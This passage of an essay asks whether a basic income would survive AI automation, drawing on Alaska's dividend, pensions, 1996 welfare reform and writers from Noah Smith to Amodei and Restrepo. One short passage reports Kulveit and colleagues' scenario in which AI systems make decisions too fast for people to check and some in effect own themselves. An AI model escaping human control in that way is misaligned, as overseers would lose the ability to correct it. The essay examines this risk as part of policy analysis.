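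The formula remains in state law, but legislators don't have to follow it, according to the Juneau Empire. Since 2017 they have set the amount in budget negotiations. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to pay the full formula amount, and won again in 2022, but the legislature has never agreed to do so.

| Year | Payment per person | How the state set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First equal payment |
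| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto of about half |
| 2022 | $2,622, or over $3,000 with energy relief | Legislature, in an election year |
| 2024 | $1,702, including an energy rebate | Legislature, in an election year |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislature |
| 2026 | $1,200, including $200 of energy relief | Legislature, in an election year |

Alaska's 2022 dividend was the highest ever in dollars (Thiessen, 2022, *Alaska dropped over $3,000 in each resident’s bank account on Tuesday*), but the 2025 dividend was the lowest on record after inflation (Juneau Independent, 2026). The basic dividend stayed at $1,000 in 2026, so it bought less again. An extra $200 came from oil revenue that rose unexpectedly because of the war with Iran.

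The fund itself did well throughout. It has earned $114.5 billion since its first deposit in 1977 and was worth $86.3 billion in early 2026, according to Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). Paying $1,000 each to a little over 600,000 people costs less than 1% of the fund's value. But the fund now pays for more than half of ordinary state operations, and the dividend costs more than any state department except education and health. A larger dividend therefore leaves legislators less money for schools unless they find it elsewhere.

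Alaska has had no personal income tax since 1980, and the state Senate rejected a new one in 2017. An income tax would have taken most from high earners, while smaller dividends took the same amount from everyone. People with little other income therefore lost the largest share of their income. A $1,000 cut takes $4,000 from a family of four, which is 10% of a $40,000 income but 2% of a $200,000 income.

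The votes of a mostly working population have protected much of the program. The principal remains untouched, all eligible residents still get equal payments, the state has added no work requirement or means test, and payments have tended to be larger in election years. Hammond was right that residents would defend the fund, but their votes didn't protect the amount of the dividend, which was harder to defend than its existence because a smaller payment can always be presented as a budget compromise.

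The cut to Alaska's dividend isn't clear evidence that owners overpowered voters. Alaskans also use the schools and roads that the fund now pays for, and many of them would rather accept a smaller dividend than pay income tax. The dividend was also never large enough to live on, so cutting it did not threaten most families with destitution. People who depended entirely on such a payment would presumably fight harder to keep it, but they would have no wages to fall back on during the fight.

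### Half the population already lives without wages

The American policy analyst Matt Bruenig thinks the discussion makes an old problem look new. *The Best Way to Eradicate Poverty* (2018), published by the People's Policy Project, the think tank he founded, reports that about half of Americans had no earnings from work in the year it studied. They were mainly children, older people, disabled people, students and carers. No large group of employers needed their work that year, yet most had food and housing.

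Bruenig's (2026) *Labor-saving technologies and the welfare state*, an essay in The Argument, applies this to AI. He writes that capitalist economies pay people for work and for owning capital, but many people can't work at any given time and a few people own most of the capital. AI may make both problems larger, but he argues that governments already know how to handle them. They can tax the gains, pay generous unemployment benefits, provide child allowances, education and healthcare that don't depend on having a job, and bring more capital into social ownership. Americans already move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year.

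Many of those 60 million moves end in another job within months, so they show that a country can cope with turnover but are weaker evidence about permanent joblessness. Bruenig's point about people who never work is stronger. In 2017 social insurance programmes reduced poverty by 44% among American children, 69% among older people and 60% among disabled adults, according to Brookings' *The safety net should work for working-age adults* (2024).

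Bruenig also doubts that a few AI companies will collect most of the national income. He argues that customers can easily switch between hundreds of models and that free models match or nearly match the best ones, so no company can charge a large markup for long. The best free models were still some months behind at the end of 2026, but a gap that small does limit what the leading companies can charge. Competition between developers does less to limit the income of those who own the data centres and chips that every model needs.

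Automation should make support easier to afford. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that voters now worry about the cost of an ageing population and about benefits that discourage work. Both worries would shrink if machines produced far more and the economy needed less human labour. This is a good answer to the objection that a basic income must fail because people would stop working.

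None of this explains why the people with power would choose to pay. When The Argument republished the essay, its editor wrote that the country knows how to support people who don't work, but that whether it will is "another matter entirely". A poll Bruenig cites gives some reason for doubt. Asked how to deal with unemployment caused by AI, 54% of Americans preferred creating good jobs and 17% preferred direct income support. He reads this as a sign that people are looking for unnecessary new policies. It may also mean that many voters want help to come through work, in which case support for a basic income would be weak.

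### Taxpayers who hold one another to paying

Trammell and Ho suggest that transfers might last even if the recipients had no leverage, because the pressure to keep paying would come from other taxpayers. If one rich person cheats on taxes today, the others in effect act against that person, because their taxes fund the courts and inspectors who collect the money. In their account, each of them keeps paying because anyone who stopped would be treated the same way.

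Enforcement that deters a few owners from refusing to pay tax could still collapse if enough of them refuse together. Suppose ten owners each owe 40 in tax, and an owner who refuses loses 6 for every other owner who is still paying for enforcement. If one refuses, that owner loses 54, which is more than the tax. If three refuse together, each loses 42, which is still more than the tax. If four refuse together, each loses only 36, so they are better off refusing. Each of the remaining six would then lose only 30 by refusing, so they would stop paying too.

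So ten owners can keep one another paying indefinitely, but they can also all stop, and neither situation changes unless several of them act at once. Four owners could easily agree to refuse together, but with ten million taxpayers and the same proportions, more than 3.3 million would have to do so, which is very hard to organise. An economy in which a handful of companies paid most of the tax would lose much of the protection that comes from having many taxpayers.

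The mechanism also works the same way however the government spends the money. Owners want courts, police and roads for their own use, and they could agree to keep funding only those. Trammell and Ho acknowledge this weakness. By the same logic, they write, robot owners might all make a yearly gift to the rest of the population simply because each expects the others to insist on it, and nobody proposes relying on that. A shock or a new bargain among the rich could end either arrangement.

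Today's arrangement is more secure than that, because the voters who decide on spending include tens of millions of taxpayers and tens of millions of transfer recipients, and many people are both. This is one reason pensions may be a poor guide to a basic income.

### Why pensions may be different

Pensioners believe they have earned their payments. American workers pay a tax on their wages into Social Security, the federal pension system, throughout their careers. President Franklin Roosevelt explained that with those taxes in place, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". The legal protection is weaker than the political protection he described. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, had paid in for 19 years and was drawing a pension when the government deported him in 1956 because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. It then stopped his pension. In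 1960 the US Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension by five votes to four and said that workers have no property right to future benefits that would prevent Congress from changing them.

The American and Alaskan courts largely agreed that a payment lasts as long as elected politicians keep approving it. Social Security has lasted because cutting it would anger people who feel it is theirs. Someone who had never had a job could not point to a record of contributions. Supporters of a basic income can still argue that everyone is owed a share of what earlier generations built, or of a country's resources, as Alaskans feel about their oil. That feeling preserved Alaska's dividend but did not stop it from falling below its old level.

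Taxpayers also support pensions because they expect to collect one themselves. The same self-interest could protect a basic income in the scarce-worker version of the argument. An engineer who thinks there is a 5% chance each year that a machine will replace her for good has, by her own estimate, about a 40% chance of becoming a recipient within ten years, so she has good reason to want a decent payment. Someone who owns a broad range of shares in the machines has much less to insure against, because each new machine adds to its owners' income. The motive that protects pensions would therefore be weakest in the owner version.

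Disabled people and children fit the pessimists' argument less well, since many disabled people have never worked and young children have paid nothing in. But anyone can become disabled, almost every voter has a family, and governments want children to become productive workers and taxpayers. Automation would remove only the last of these reasons for supporting them.

Finally, workers still pay for most pensions. They have leverage of their own, and many would have to support their parents if the state did not. Greece's experience suggests that pensions depend heavily on who provides the money. After 2010 its government could not borrow from private investors and relied on loans from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund. Greek pensioners had votes, public sympathy and contribution records, but the lenders still insisted on repeated pension cuts. In July 2015, 61% of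 voters rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum. About a week later the government accepted a new loan whose conditions included further savings on pensions.

### Cash welfare since 1996

In August 1996 President Bill Clinton signed a law that replaced Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the American programme that most resembled a modest guaranteed income for people without jobs. The old programme paid cash mainly to single mothers, and any family that met the conditions had a right to it. States had already let inflation reduce the typical benefit by more than 40% since 1970. The new programme gives the states a fixed sum of about $16.5 billion a year, requires recipients to work or prepare for work, and generally limits a family to five years of federal money in a lifetime.

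Congress has never raised the fixed sum to match inflation. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that favours more generous benefits, calculates that 68 of every 100 poor families with children received cash assistance in 1996, and 21 in 2020.

Affordability can't explain the change, because the old programme accounted for only about 1% of federal spending. This weakens the hope that a rich automated economy would keep paying simply because the payments were cheap. The recipients were politically weak. Fewer than one in twenty Americans received the benefit, and about two-thirds of them were children, who can't vote. Most taxpayers did not expect ever to need it, and many thought the mothers should be working.

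A basic income would differ in two ways. First, every voter would receive it, so a majority could not cut other people's payments and keep their own unless the government divided recipients into groups, as Kuwait did with its citizens. Second, supporters of the 1996 law wanted mothers to move into work, and employment among single mothers did rise in the strong economy of the late 1990s, but a time limit could move few people into jobs in a country where machines did nearly all the work.

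However, conditions on benefits can outlast their purpose. American programmes still serve working-age adults without children or an official disability badly, according to Brookings, and these are the people automation would most obviously add to the rolls. Roosevelt Institute's *From Safety Net to Power Base* (2026) argues that President Donald Trump's 2025 budget law will cut tens of millions of people off from healthcare and food assistance to pay for tax cuts for the wealthy. The institute campaigns for larger programmes, and its figure is well above the 10 million additional uninsured people the Congressional Budget Office expected by 2034. But the law does treat groups differently. From 2027 it requires many adults without disabilities to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month to keep Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It left Social Security benefits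 unchanged and gave people aged 65 and over a new tax deduction of up to $6,000.

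## 2014 to 2026: the argument restated for AI

Pensioners, Gulf citizens and Alaskans all live in economies that still need millions of workers. From 2014 onwards, several writers asked what would happen to people who receive transfers if production needed almost nobody. Workers would no longer be scarce, and no strike could stop production. The remaining parties would be the owners of the machines and a state that might no longer need its people.

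### Cheap robots and armed force

In *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (2014), the American economist Noah Smith worried more about weapons than about jobs, which were the subject of most forecasts about robots at the time.

In Smith's account, guns gave ordinary people political power. Before guns, noblemen who had trained all their lives dominated the battlefield. A farmer with a gun and two weeks' training could shoot a nobleman, so rulers came to depend on large numbers of people who could fight for them or against them. Even Stalin and Mao had to win mass support. Smith expected autonomous drones to become cheaper than infantry, which would let a small group impose its will whatever the public thought.

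The news site Quartz also ran the essay, as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. Smith treated redistribution as the last resort if robots took most jobs, but he doubted that rich people with robot armies would let anyone collect the tax to fund it. In the model of revolt, drones would make an uprising so costly that the rich would not need to prevent one with transfers.

Smith assumed that drones would be cheap and that only the rich would have them. But the AK-47 helped guerrillas because it was cheap, and rebels could buy cheap drones too. The rich would keep their advantage only if the larger swarm usually won. Smith also treated rich people and governments as if they were the same. In a democracy the army belongs to the state, so its drones would serve the government that collects the tax. Owners would have to capture the state, or build armies of their own, before drones could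 help them avoid the tax.

### Whether the gains could cover the losses

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered whether a government could compensate workers at all. They traced inequality from AI to two sources. Innovators collect profits from their inventions, and the inventions change what labour and other inputs are worth, so wages can fall while the owners of scarce inputs gain.

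Taxing those gains need not shrink the economy if the tax is non-distortionary, meaning that nobody can lower their bill by working or investing less. A tax on bare land is the textbook example, because the amount of land is fixed. Korinek and Stiglitz concluded that, under plausible conditions, such taxes could compensate people who would otherwise lose, even if machines came to dominate human labour.

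Suppose an economy produces 1,000, of which workers earn 600 and owners receive 400. Machines then double output to 2,000 but cut total wages to 100. A transfer of 500 would restore workers' old income and still leave owners with 1,400. Owners would be better off than before automation with any transfer below 1,500.

The size of the transfer depends on workers' bargaining power, which changes over time. While they can still block the machines, they can hold out for at least 500, because without a deal they keep their 600. Once the machines are running, they have only 100 to fall back on. They would therefore need to secure the payment before the machines arrive, since a promise to pay later might not be kept. Acemoglu and Robinson described this problem.

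### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine were less hopeful in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published in April 2025, because they asked what a government would gain by paying. The series includes a version of *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*.

Drago and Laine begin with how companies would replace their staff. In their example, an AI system does a junior employee's job better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Most firms would first stop hiring junior staff, then wait for a recession to announce layoffs, and do the same one level up as the systems improved, until only the top executives remained. Drago and Laine accept that regulation and unions could slow this down, and that robots will lag behind office software.

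Governments would then draw much more of their revenue from companies that own or use AI. In 2022 company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine treat a rise in the company-tax share towards those oil shares as the warning sign. A government in that position loses little revenue when its citizens earn nothing, so it gains little revenue from schools or unemployment benefits that help them earn.

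They expect AI to weaken this motive more than oil does. An oil-rich ruler has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out, and still needs people to staff the ministries and the army. AI does not run out, and it could eventually do those jobs too.

A basic income, in their view, would run into several obstacles:

- Governments already have large debts, and the growth that could fund a large payment depends on general-purpose robots. Many office workers could lose their jobs before that growth arrives.
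- People on high salaries may not be satisfied with the same payment as everyone else.
- AI companies would pay much of the tax, so a country that taxed them to support its people could fall behind one that did not.
- Governments would find it hard to extend the payment to foreigners, so people in countries without AI companies could be left out.

Even in their best case, society resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives comfortably but people without capital can no longer change much beyond their own social circle.

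The claim about falling behind matters because it would apply even to a government that sincerely wanted to pay a basic income. Suppose two rival countries each produce 1,000 a year, and every 100 they invest adds 50 to yearly output. One invests 30% of its output each year and grows by 15% a year. The other spends a third of that money on a basic income, invests the rest, and grows by 10%. After ten years the first produces about 4,050 and the second about 2,590, so the second might cut the payment for fear of falling further behind.

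But the second country could instead tax what its owners spend on themselves. Both countries would then invest 30% and grow equally fast, so rivalry would be no reason to cut the payment. The claim is strongest if owners consume very little, or if they can move to the country with the lower tax.

### States that can manage without their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues, writing three months before Drago and Laine, put less weight on greed. They argue that people keep economies and governments working in their interest partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because those systems need them. That need may be the stronger influence, and automation could remove it even if no law were repealed.

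They trace this loss through taxes, with a comparison to rentier states, and then through security and law. Governments today have to avoid antagonising the population because soldiers and police are drawn from it, and may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. AI systems doing the same jobs would have no such ties to the population. If AI also drafts and interprets the law, the rules could become too complex for citizens to use. A person who lost a basic income through an automated decision might be unable to work out how to appeal.

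Competition with other states, lower costs and the wish for tighter control would all encourage governments to make these changes. Officials could have a good reason for each step, so nobody would need to plan the result.

Basic income appears in the milder of the two outcomes, called relative disempowerment. In it, wages shrink towards zero as a share of the economy, but people live well on transfers or investments while AI systems make more of the decisions about what to produce.

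In the harsher outcome, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AI systems compete with them for land, energy and raw materials, which raises the price of necessities. If a basic income doubled while food and housing prices tripled, it would buy a third less of both. Linking the payment to average prices might not help, because cheap software and entertainment could hold the average down.

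Kulveit and colleagues also object to relying on generous transfers. A state that taxes its citizens depends on them to some extent. If it becomes the main source of their income, it gains economic leverage over them while needing them less. This is a serious objection to benefits that officials can adjust for each person. An unconditional payment gives officials less to threaten people with, although Kuwait's revocations show that a government can still decide who qualifies.

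### Amodei's appeal to billionaires

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Its economic section, "Player piano", has the same title as Vonnegut's novel. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

Amodei focuses on the size of private fortunes. The oil magnate John D. Rockefeller's wealth equalled about 2% of American GDP, or $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei can imagine AI companies and the firms around them taking in $3 trillion a year, with some personal fortunes well into the trillions. A small group with that much money could in effect control government policy, while everyone else would have lost the economic leverage that he regards as democracy's backstop.

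He worries that this has already started. Data centres account for a substantial part of American growth, so the government has reason to please technology companies, and the companies have become reluctant to criticise the government.

Amodei's main answer is progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies. Later in 2026, he added in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a universal basic income might be necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it.

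His figures suggest that taxing AI companies alone would not be enough. If the American government took the entire $3 trillion in revenue, much of which would not be profit, it could pay about $8,800 a year to each of roughly 340 million residents. The economic growth he expects matters more. At 10% a year, a $30 trillion economy would reach about $78 trillion after ten years, and a tenth of that would pay about $23,000 a year per person.

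Amodei tells billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". The elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory make concessions for the same reason. But Amodei also fears that people's votes and work will come to matter less, which would weaken their power to impose a tax. A billionaire who believed this forecast might therefore decide to wait.

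Amodei also suggests that companies might one day pay employees long after their work has lost its economic value. New York's longshoremen had a similar guarantee, but they won it by refusing to accept job cuts without it. Amodei's version would depend on the employer's goodwill and would reach only people who already worked for a rich company.

His own company would pay the taxes he recommends, which makes his support for them more credible and his criticism of "poorly designed" wealth taxes less credible. Fortune (2026) quotes him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the power that AI has concentrated in a few companies. He and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and he thinks people at the forefront of the boom should give away power as well. Donating money doesn't necessarily give up power, since a founder can give away most of a fortune and keep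 shares that carry extra votes.

### Would rulers still need support?

Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist incentives for a long time, but they expect incentives to outweigh them eventually. They cite a 2024 article, *Anarchy as Architect*, which argues that states have to adopt forms of government that let them compete with their rivals. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and power became concentrated. Iron could equip whole armies, and power spread again.

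Because such examples cover centuries and many states, they give a recipient little idea of whether a payment will last for thirty years. Rich countries have also supported disabled people for decades with little economic reason. Drago and Laine also cite *The Great Leveler*, in which the historian Walter Scheidel found that only war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics had greatly reduced inequality. That is evidence that an equal society is unlikely, but a basic income could last in a very unequal one.

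Rulers may also need support for reasons unrelated to money. Drago and Laine write that powerful organisations look after people who bring in revenue or can affect their hold on power. Full automation removes the revenue, but rulers who can lose office still have reason to look after the people who can affect whether they keep it.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had natural resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy support with welfare.

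Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can return to repression once the danger has passed, and that AI surveillance would let governments detect nearly all serious threats. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. This narrows the disagreement, because a government facing free elections would need recipients' votes and so have a strong reason to pay them. The payment would fail in a democracy only if elections first lost much of their force.

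Amodei, and Kulveit and colleagues, suggest how a majority could lose its basic income, through concentrated wealth, politicians who depend on AI for advice, and police who need little public cooperation. These pressures are plausible, but it is harder to explain why a majority would accept losing its only income, especially if the dispute were simply over the size of a monthly payment.

### Would owners control their machines?

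Drago and Laine assume that owners can direct the AI systems they pay for, within the limits of the systems' training. Owners could then buy the talent that they now struggle to hire.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would keep this control. Competition would push companies to leave more decisions to AI, which would work too fast and at too large a scale for people to check. Some systems might in effect own themselves. Owners would then lose leverage along with everyone else, and recipients might have nobody to bargain with. A basic income could continue for a while out of routine, but no person would have both a reason to protect it and the power to do so.

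Limits on owners' control could also protect recipients. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, ideally including police use. He wants those used elsewhere to respond to courts, legislation and senior officers. Judges or a legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek legitimate oversight.

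If that worked, a robot could refuse an unlawful order, as a soldier can, and Smith's robot lords could not rely on their armies. But a government that planned to break the law would avoid buying such robots or would alter them, so the protection would depend on someone outside the government being able to inspect its robots.

### Would people act in time?

*Why do we need social singularity*, which the philosopher Petr Jedlička published in August 2026, criticises the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes the situation worse. People who lose their jobs also organise, and their resistance can slow or redirect a technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI during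 their 2023 strike.

Jedlička thinks that displaced professionals may be better at organising than earlier workers were. He adds that whom the public blames for layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. He expects countries to differ, partly because the European Union has stronger traditions of social security and workers' rights than the United States. A basic income could then survive in some places and fail in others, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of influence.

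His examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the screenwriters still had work to withhold. He also accepts that a government might crush an uprising and become stronger. His more useful point is that people may react to the expectation of full automation before it arrives, while employers still need them. He calls a reaction large enough to change the course of AI a "social singularity". A warning such as *The Intelligence Curse* might then help prevent what it predicts.

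Voters may see little need for a basic income while wages are high and their bargaining power is greatest. Kulveit and colleagues include a chart, inspired by simulations by Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. Drago and Laine quote the researcher Matthew Barnett's guess of a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045.

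AI may also improve much faster than legislatures can act. Drago and Laine relied on an estimate by the evaluator METR that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, those tasks would become about 11 times longer over a two-year term of Congress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act. In four years, AI models went from hardly being able to write one working line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI developers.

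Companies adopt AI more slowly than developers improve it, which gives voters more time to respond. Amodei allowed for this delay when he predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He regards his proposals, including taxes, as ways to gain time. But slower change would not necessarily help voters, because they may never think a small loss of jobs each year is worth fighting. Sudden mass layoffs would be hard to ignore, though they would leave little time to respond.

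People might use AI themselves to organise and bargain. Drago and Laine consider a version of this idea in which new coordination tools let societies escape competitive pressure, but they expect AI to replace workers before such tools are ready. A simpler precaution would be to pass a basic income law early, while voters still have leverage, with payments that rise as wages fall. Alaska's experience suggests that voters would need to keep defending the law after it passed, since legislators there ignore the dividend formula even though it is still law.

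### The criticism from the left

The LPE Project complains that technology executives' basic income plans ignore who controls the machines. This complaint would apply even if the payment were secure, because people living on it would still have no say in what companies built or whom the machines served.

Amodei's proposals only partly address this. He wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, and he mentions universal capital accounts as an alternative to cash. But the companies would still choose their products and customers, and recipients would get a share of the proceeds.

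Drago and Laine share the worry about control but distrust the state as an owner. They point to the Soviet Union, where the concentration of power was supposed to be temporary under Marxist theory, but Stalin used it to impose some of the harshest policies in history. They would rather spread AI widely, so that ordinary people can use it to earn a living and no single group controls it.

Kulveit and colleagues' warning about states that pay everyone's income applies here too. A government that took over the machines would both own the source of the payment and distribute it. Recipients would be safer than under private owners only if they could still remove the people in charge.

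## 2023 to 2026: who is hard to replace now?

Forecasts of an automated economy assume that production will need fewer people, but the evidence so far is mixed. One reason is that automation can give the remaining workers more bargaining power for years before it makes them unnecessary.

### The last ten per cent of a job

In May 2026 Amodei suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would spend their time on the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) applies this idea to a lawyer. If software reviews the routine documents, the lawyer has more time to understand the client and try out a strategy. The service gets better and cheaper, so more people may buy it. If they don't, the same amount of legal work needs fewer lawyers.

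The hopeful case depends on tasks being complements, meaning that doing one better makes the others worth more. In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model of this, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one botched step can ruin the whole product. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do.

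Suppose a person has eight hours for four essential tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the product is the four qualities multiplied together. Two hours each gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality of 2, the person can spend 2 hours and 40 minutes on each of the other three, and the value rises to 38. If it takes over two tasks, the value rises to 64. The whole gain comes from the time the machine frees, since it does the tasks no better than the person did.

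Now suppose that machines do three of the tasks, the person spends all eight hours on the last one, and the machines keep improving.

| Quality of the machines | Value with the person on the last task | Value if machines do all four | Lost if the person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| 4 | 512 | 256 | 256 |
| 6 | 1,728 | 1,296 | 432 |
| 7 | 2,744 | 2,401 | 343 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |

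The last column measures the worker's leverage. Under the even split from the earlier bargaining model, a worker with no other offer would get half of it. Leverage grows ninefold as the machines improve from 2 to 6, then falls to zero by 8. It peaks when the machine is three-quarters as good as the person at the last task. After that, each improvement adds more to the value of the employer's alternative than to the value of the worker's product. If the machine could not do the last task at all, the employer would lose the whole product when the person left, and leverage would keep growing.

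The example favors the worker by assuming that buyers pay in full for every gain in value, whereas in a real market the price would fall as the product became plentiful. Gans also warns that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker's contribution and the firm's outside option can improve together.

Employers may also automate several tasks at once instead of one by one. Suppose machines of quality 4 cost 100 each. Automating one task adds 60 to the value of the product, so the employer would not do it. Automating three tasks costs 300 and adds 496. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, describes a related pattern in jobs where practice at one task makes a person better at the next. Automating the first few tasks barely changes output, and automating the rest changes it much more. A worker in such a job might notice little for years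 and then have very little time to organise.

The kind of work left after automation matters as much as the amount. Gans describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on this. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it, so wages can rise while employment falls. If a machine does the most expert part instead, more people can do the rest, so employment can rise while wages fall. Only the clerks who stay in the harder job resemble the producers in the scarce-worker version of the argument.

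Employers also decide which tasks make up a job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* models a job's wage as depending on its most expert task, so an employer wastes money by giving an expert routine work. A hospital whose AI reads scans could keep one senior clinician to consult with doctors and hire a specialist to monitor the software. It would then depend on fewer experts, even if the amount of expert work stayed the same.

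### Once machines can do every task

A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *O-Ring Automation* (2026), takes Gans and Goldfarb's result as a sign that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic on economics, expects that share to fall to zero. They disagree because Restrepo assumes that AI, given enough computing power, will eventually be able to do the last task too.

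Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy must have more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed without holding growth back. His examples of likely bottlenecks are producing food and energy, moving goods, policing and doing science. Crafts, hospitality and live entertainment are probably supplementary.

If people kept some of the bottleneck work, the machines' part of production would grow with the supply of chips while the human part did not grow. By the O-ring logic, the human part would become extremely valuable, which would raise the remaining workers' pay but also the reward for replacing them with machines. Companies would therefore move computing power into that work until they had automated every bottleneck.

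Once a machine can do a job, the cost of the computing power it needs sets a ceiling on the wage. Suppose reproducing a radiologist's work for a year takes 50 units of computing power, and each unit would otherwise add $2,000 to the economy's output. No hospital would then pay her more than $100,000. If she had earned $150,000 before, her pay would drop by a third. A strike would achieve little at that wage, because the hospital could spend the $100,000 on computing instead.

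The speed of the change depends on which input is scarce. If computing power is scarce, wages move smoothly, because companies automate a task only when the saving justifies the cost of the chips. If chips are plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, wages move in jumps. Workers whose tasks algorithms can't yet do can earn large premiums, but each worker's premium disappears once a breakthrough automates the last of those tasks. In this model, scarce workers have leverage only temporarily, and it eventually passes to owners.

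Labour's share of income then depends on how much of the economy's total computing power is human. If machines supply nine times as much as people, workers get at most 10%. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, and 10^21 for all the world's computers in 2023. Using the lower brain estimate, those computers matched about 100,000 people. To match eight billion, they would have to become 80,000 times as powerful, which would take about 16 years if capacity doubled every year. Software needs far less computing than a brain for many tasks, so machines could match people at those tasks much sooner.

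Restrepo also shows that total wages would not fall below their old level. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before, so the rest of the economy would have to pay them at least that much. He notes that the argument weakens if production also needs scarce land or energy, because the zone would have to compete for them. Kulveit and colleagues' harsher outcome begins with that competition. Even in Restrepo's better case, people would be richer on average, but withholding their work would have less effect. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers stopped working, but that "we would not be missed" in the later economy.

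His supplementary jobs show that people can be employed without having much leverage. A country might still have millions of paid, popular musicians, waiters and guides, but production could continue without them. A strike by these workers would disrupt people's leisure but would not threaten the tax base or the electricity supply. So the third premise, that recipients have nothing comparable to withhold, could be true even in a country with high employment.

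Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, expect the last stage of automation to be slow. In their model, machines learn from the data that production generates, and people's share of tasks falls by a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. If the share halved every time the elapsed time doubled, it would be 40% after five years, 20% after ten, 10% after twenty and 5% after forty. Meanwhile, output would grow explosively and long-run wages would stagnate. Such a slow decline would give a shrinking group of essential workers decades to use their leverage, for themselves or for other people.

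### What American pay and jobs figures can show

Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a separate measure of workers' share of output for businesses outside farming, which includes an estimate for the work of self-employed people. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, reports that this share was 52.8% in the second quarter, down from 63.9% in early 2000 and the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of the fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so current AI can't be the main cause. Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record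 low*, lists globalisation and weaker unions as causes alongside automation.

AI could still have caused part of the recent drop in labour's share, though not always by replacing workers. Gross domestic income includes the money that companies set aside as their equipment wears out. Chips lose value quickly, so a data-centre boom can lower labour's share even if no owner is better off and no worker has lost a job. Labour's share also doesn't measure how many people have bargaining power. A researcher's $100 million pay package adds as much to it as 2,000 salaries of $50,000.

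The figures also do not show when human leverage will end. At the average pace since 2000, the Bureau's measure would take more than 120 years to reach zero, but at the pace of the second quarter of 2026, when it fell by 0.9 points, it would take about 15. Owners still spend around half of the income from production on people.

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by two American research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The report projected the trend of 2005 to 2019 forward and found 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer than the 33.4 million the trend implied. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The researchers found that companies were mainly failing to hire people rather than laying them off. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below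 its recent average, while it hardly changed elsewhere.

The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports their caution. White-collar employment had been falling for more than two years by February 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" (quoted in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, 2026).

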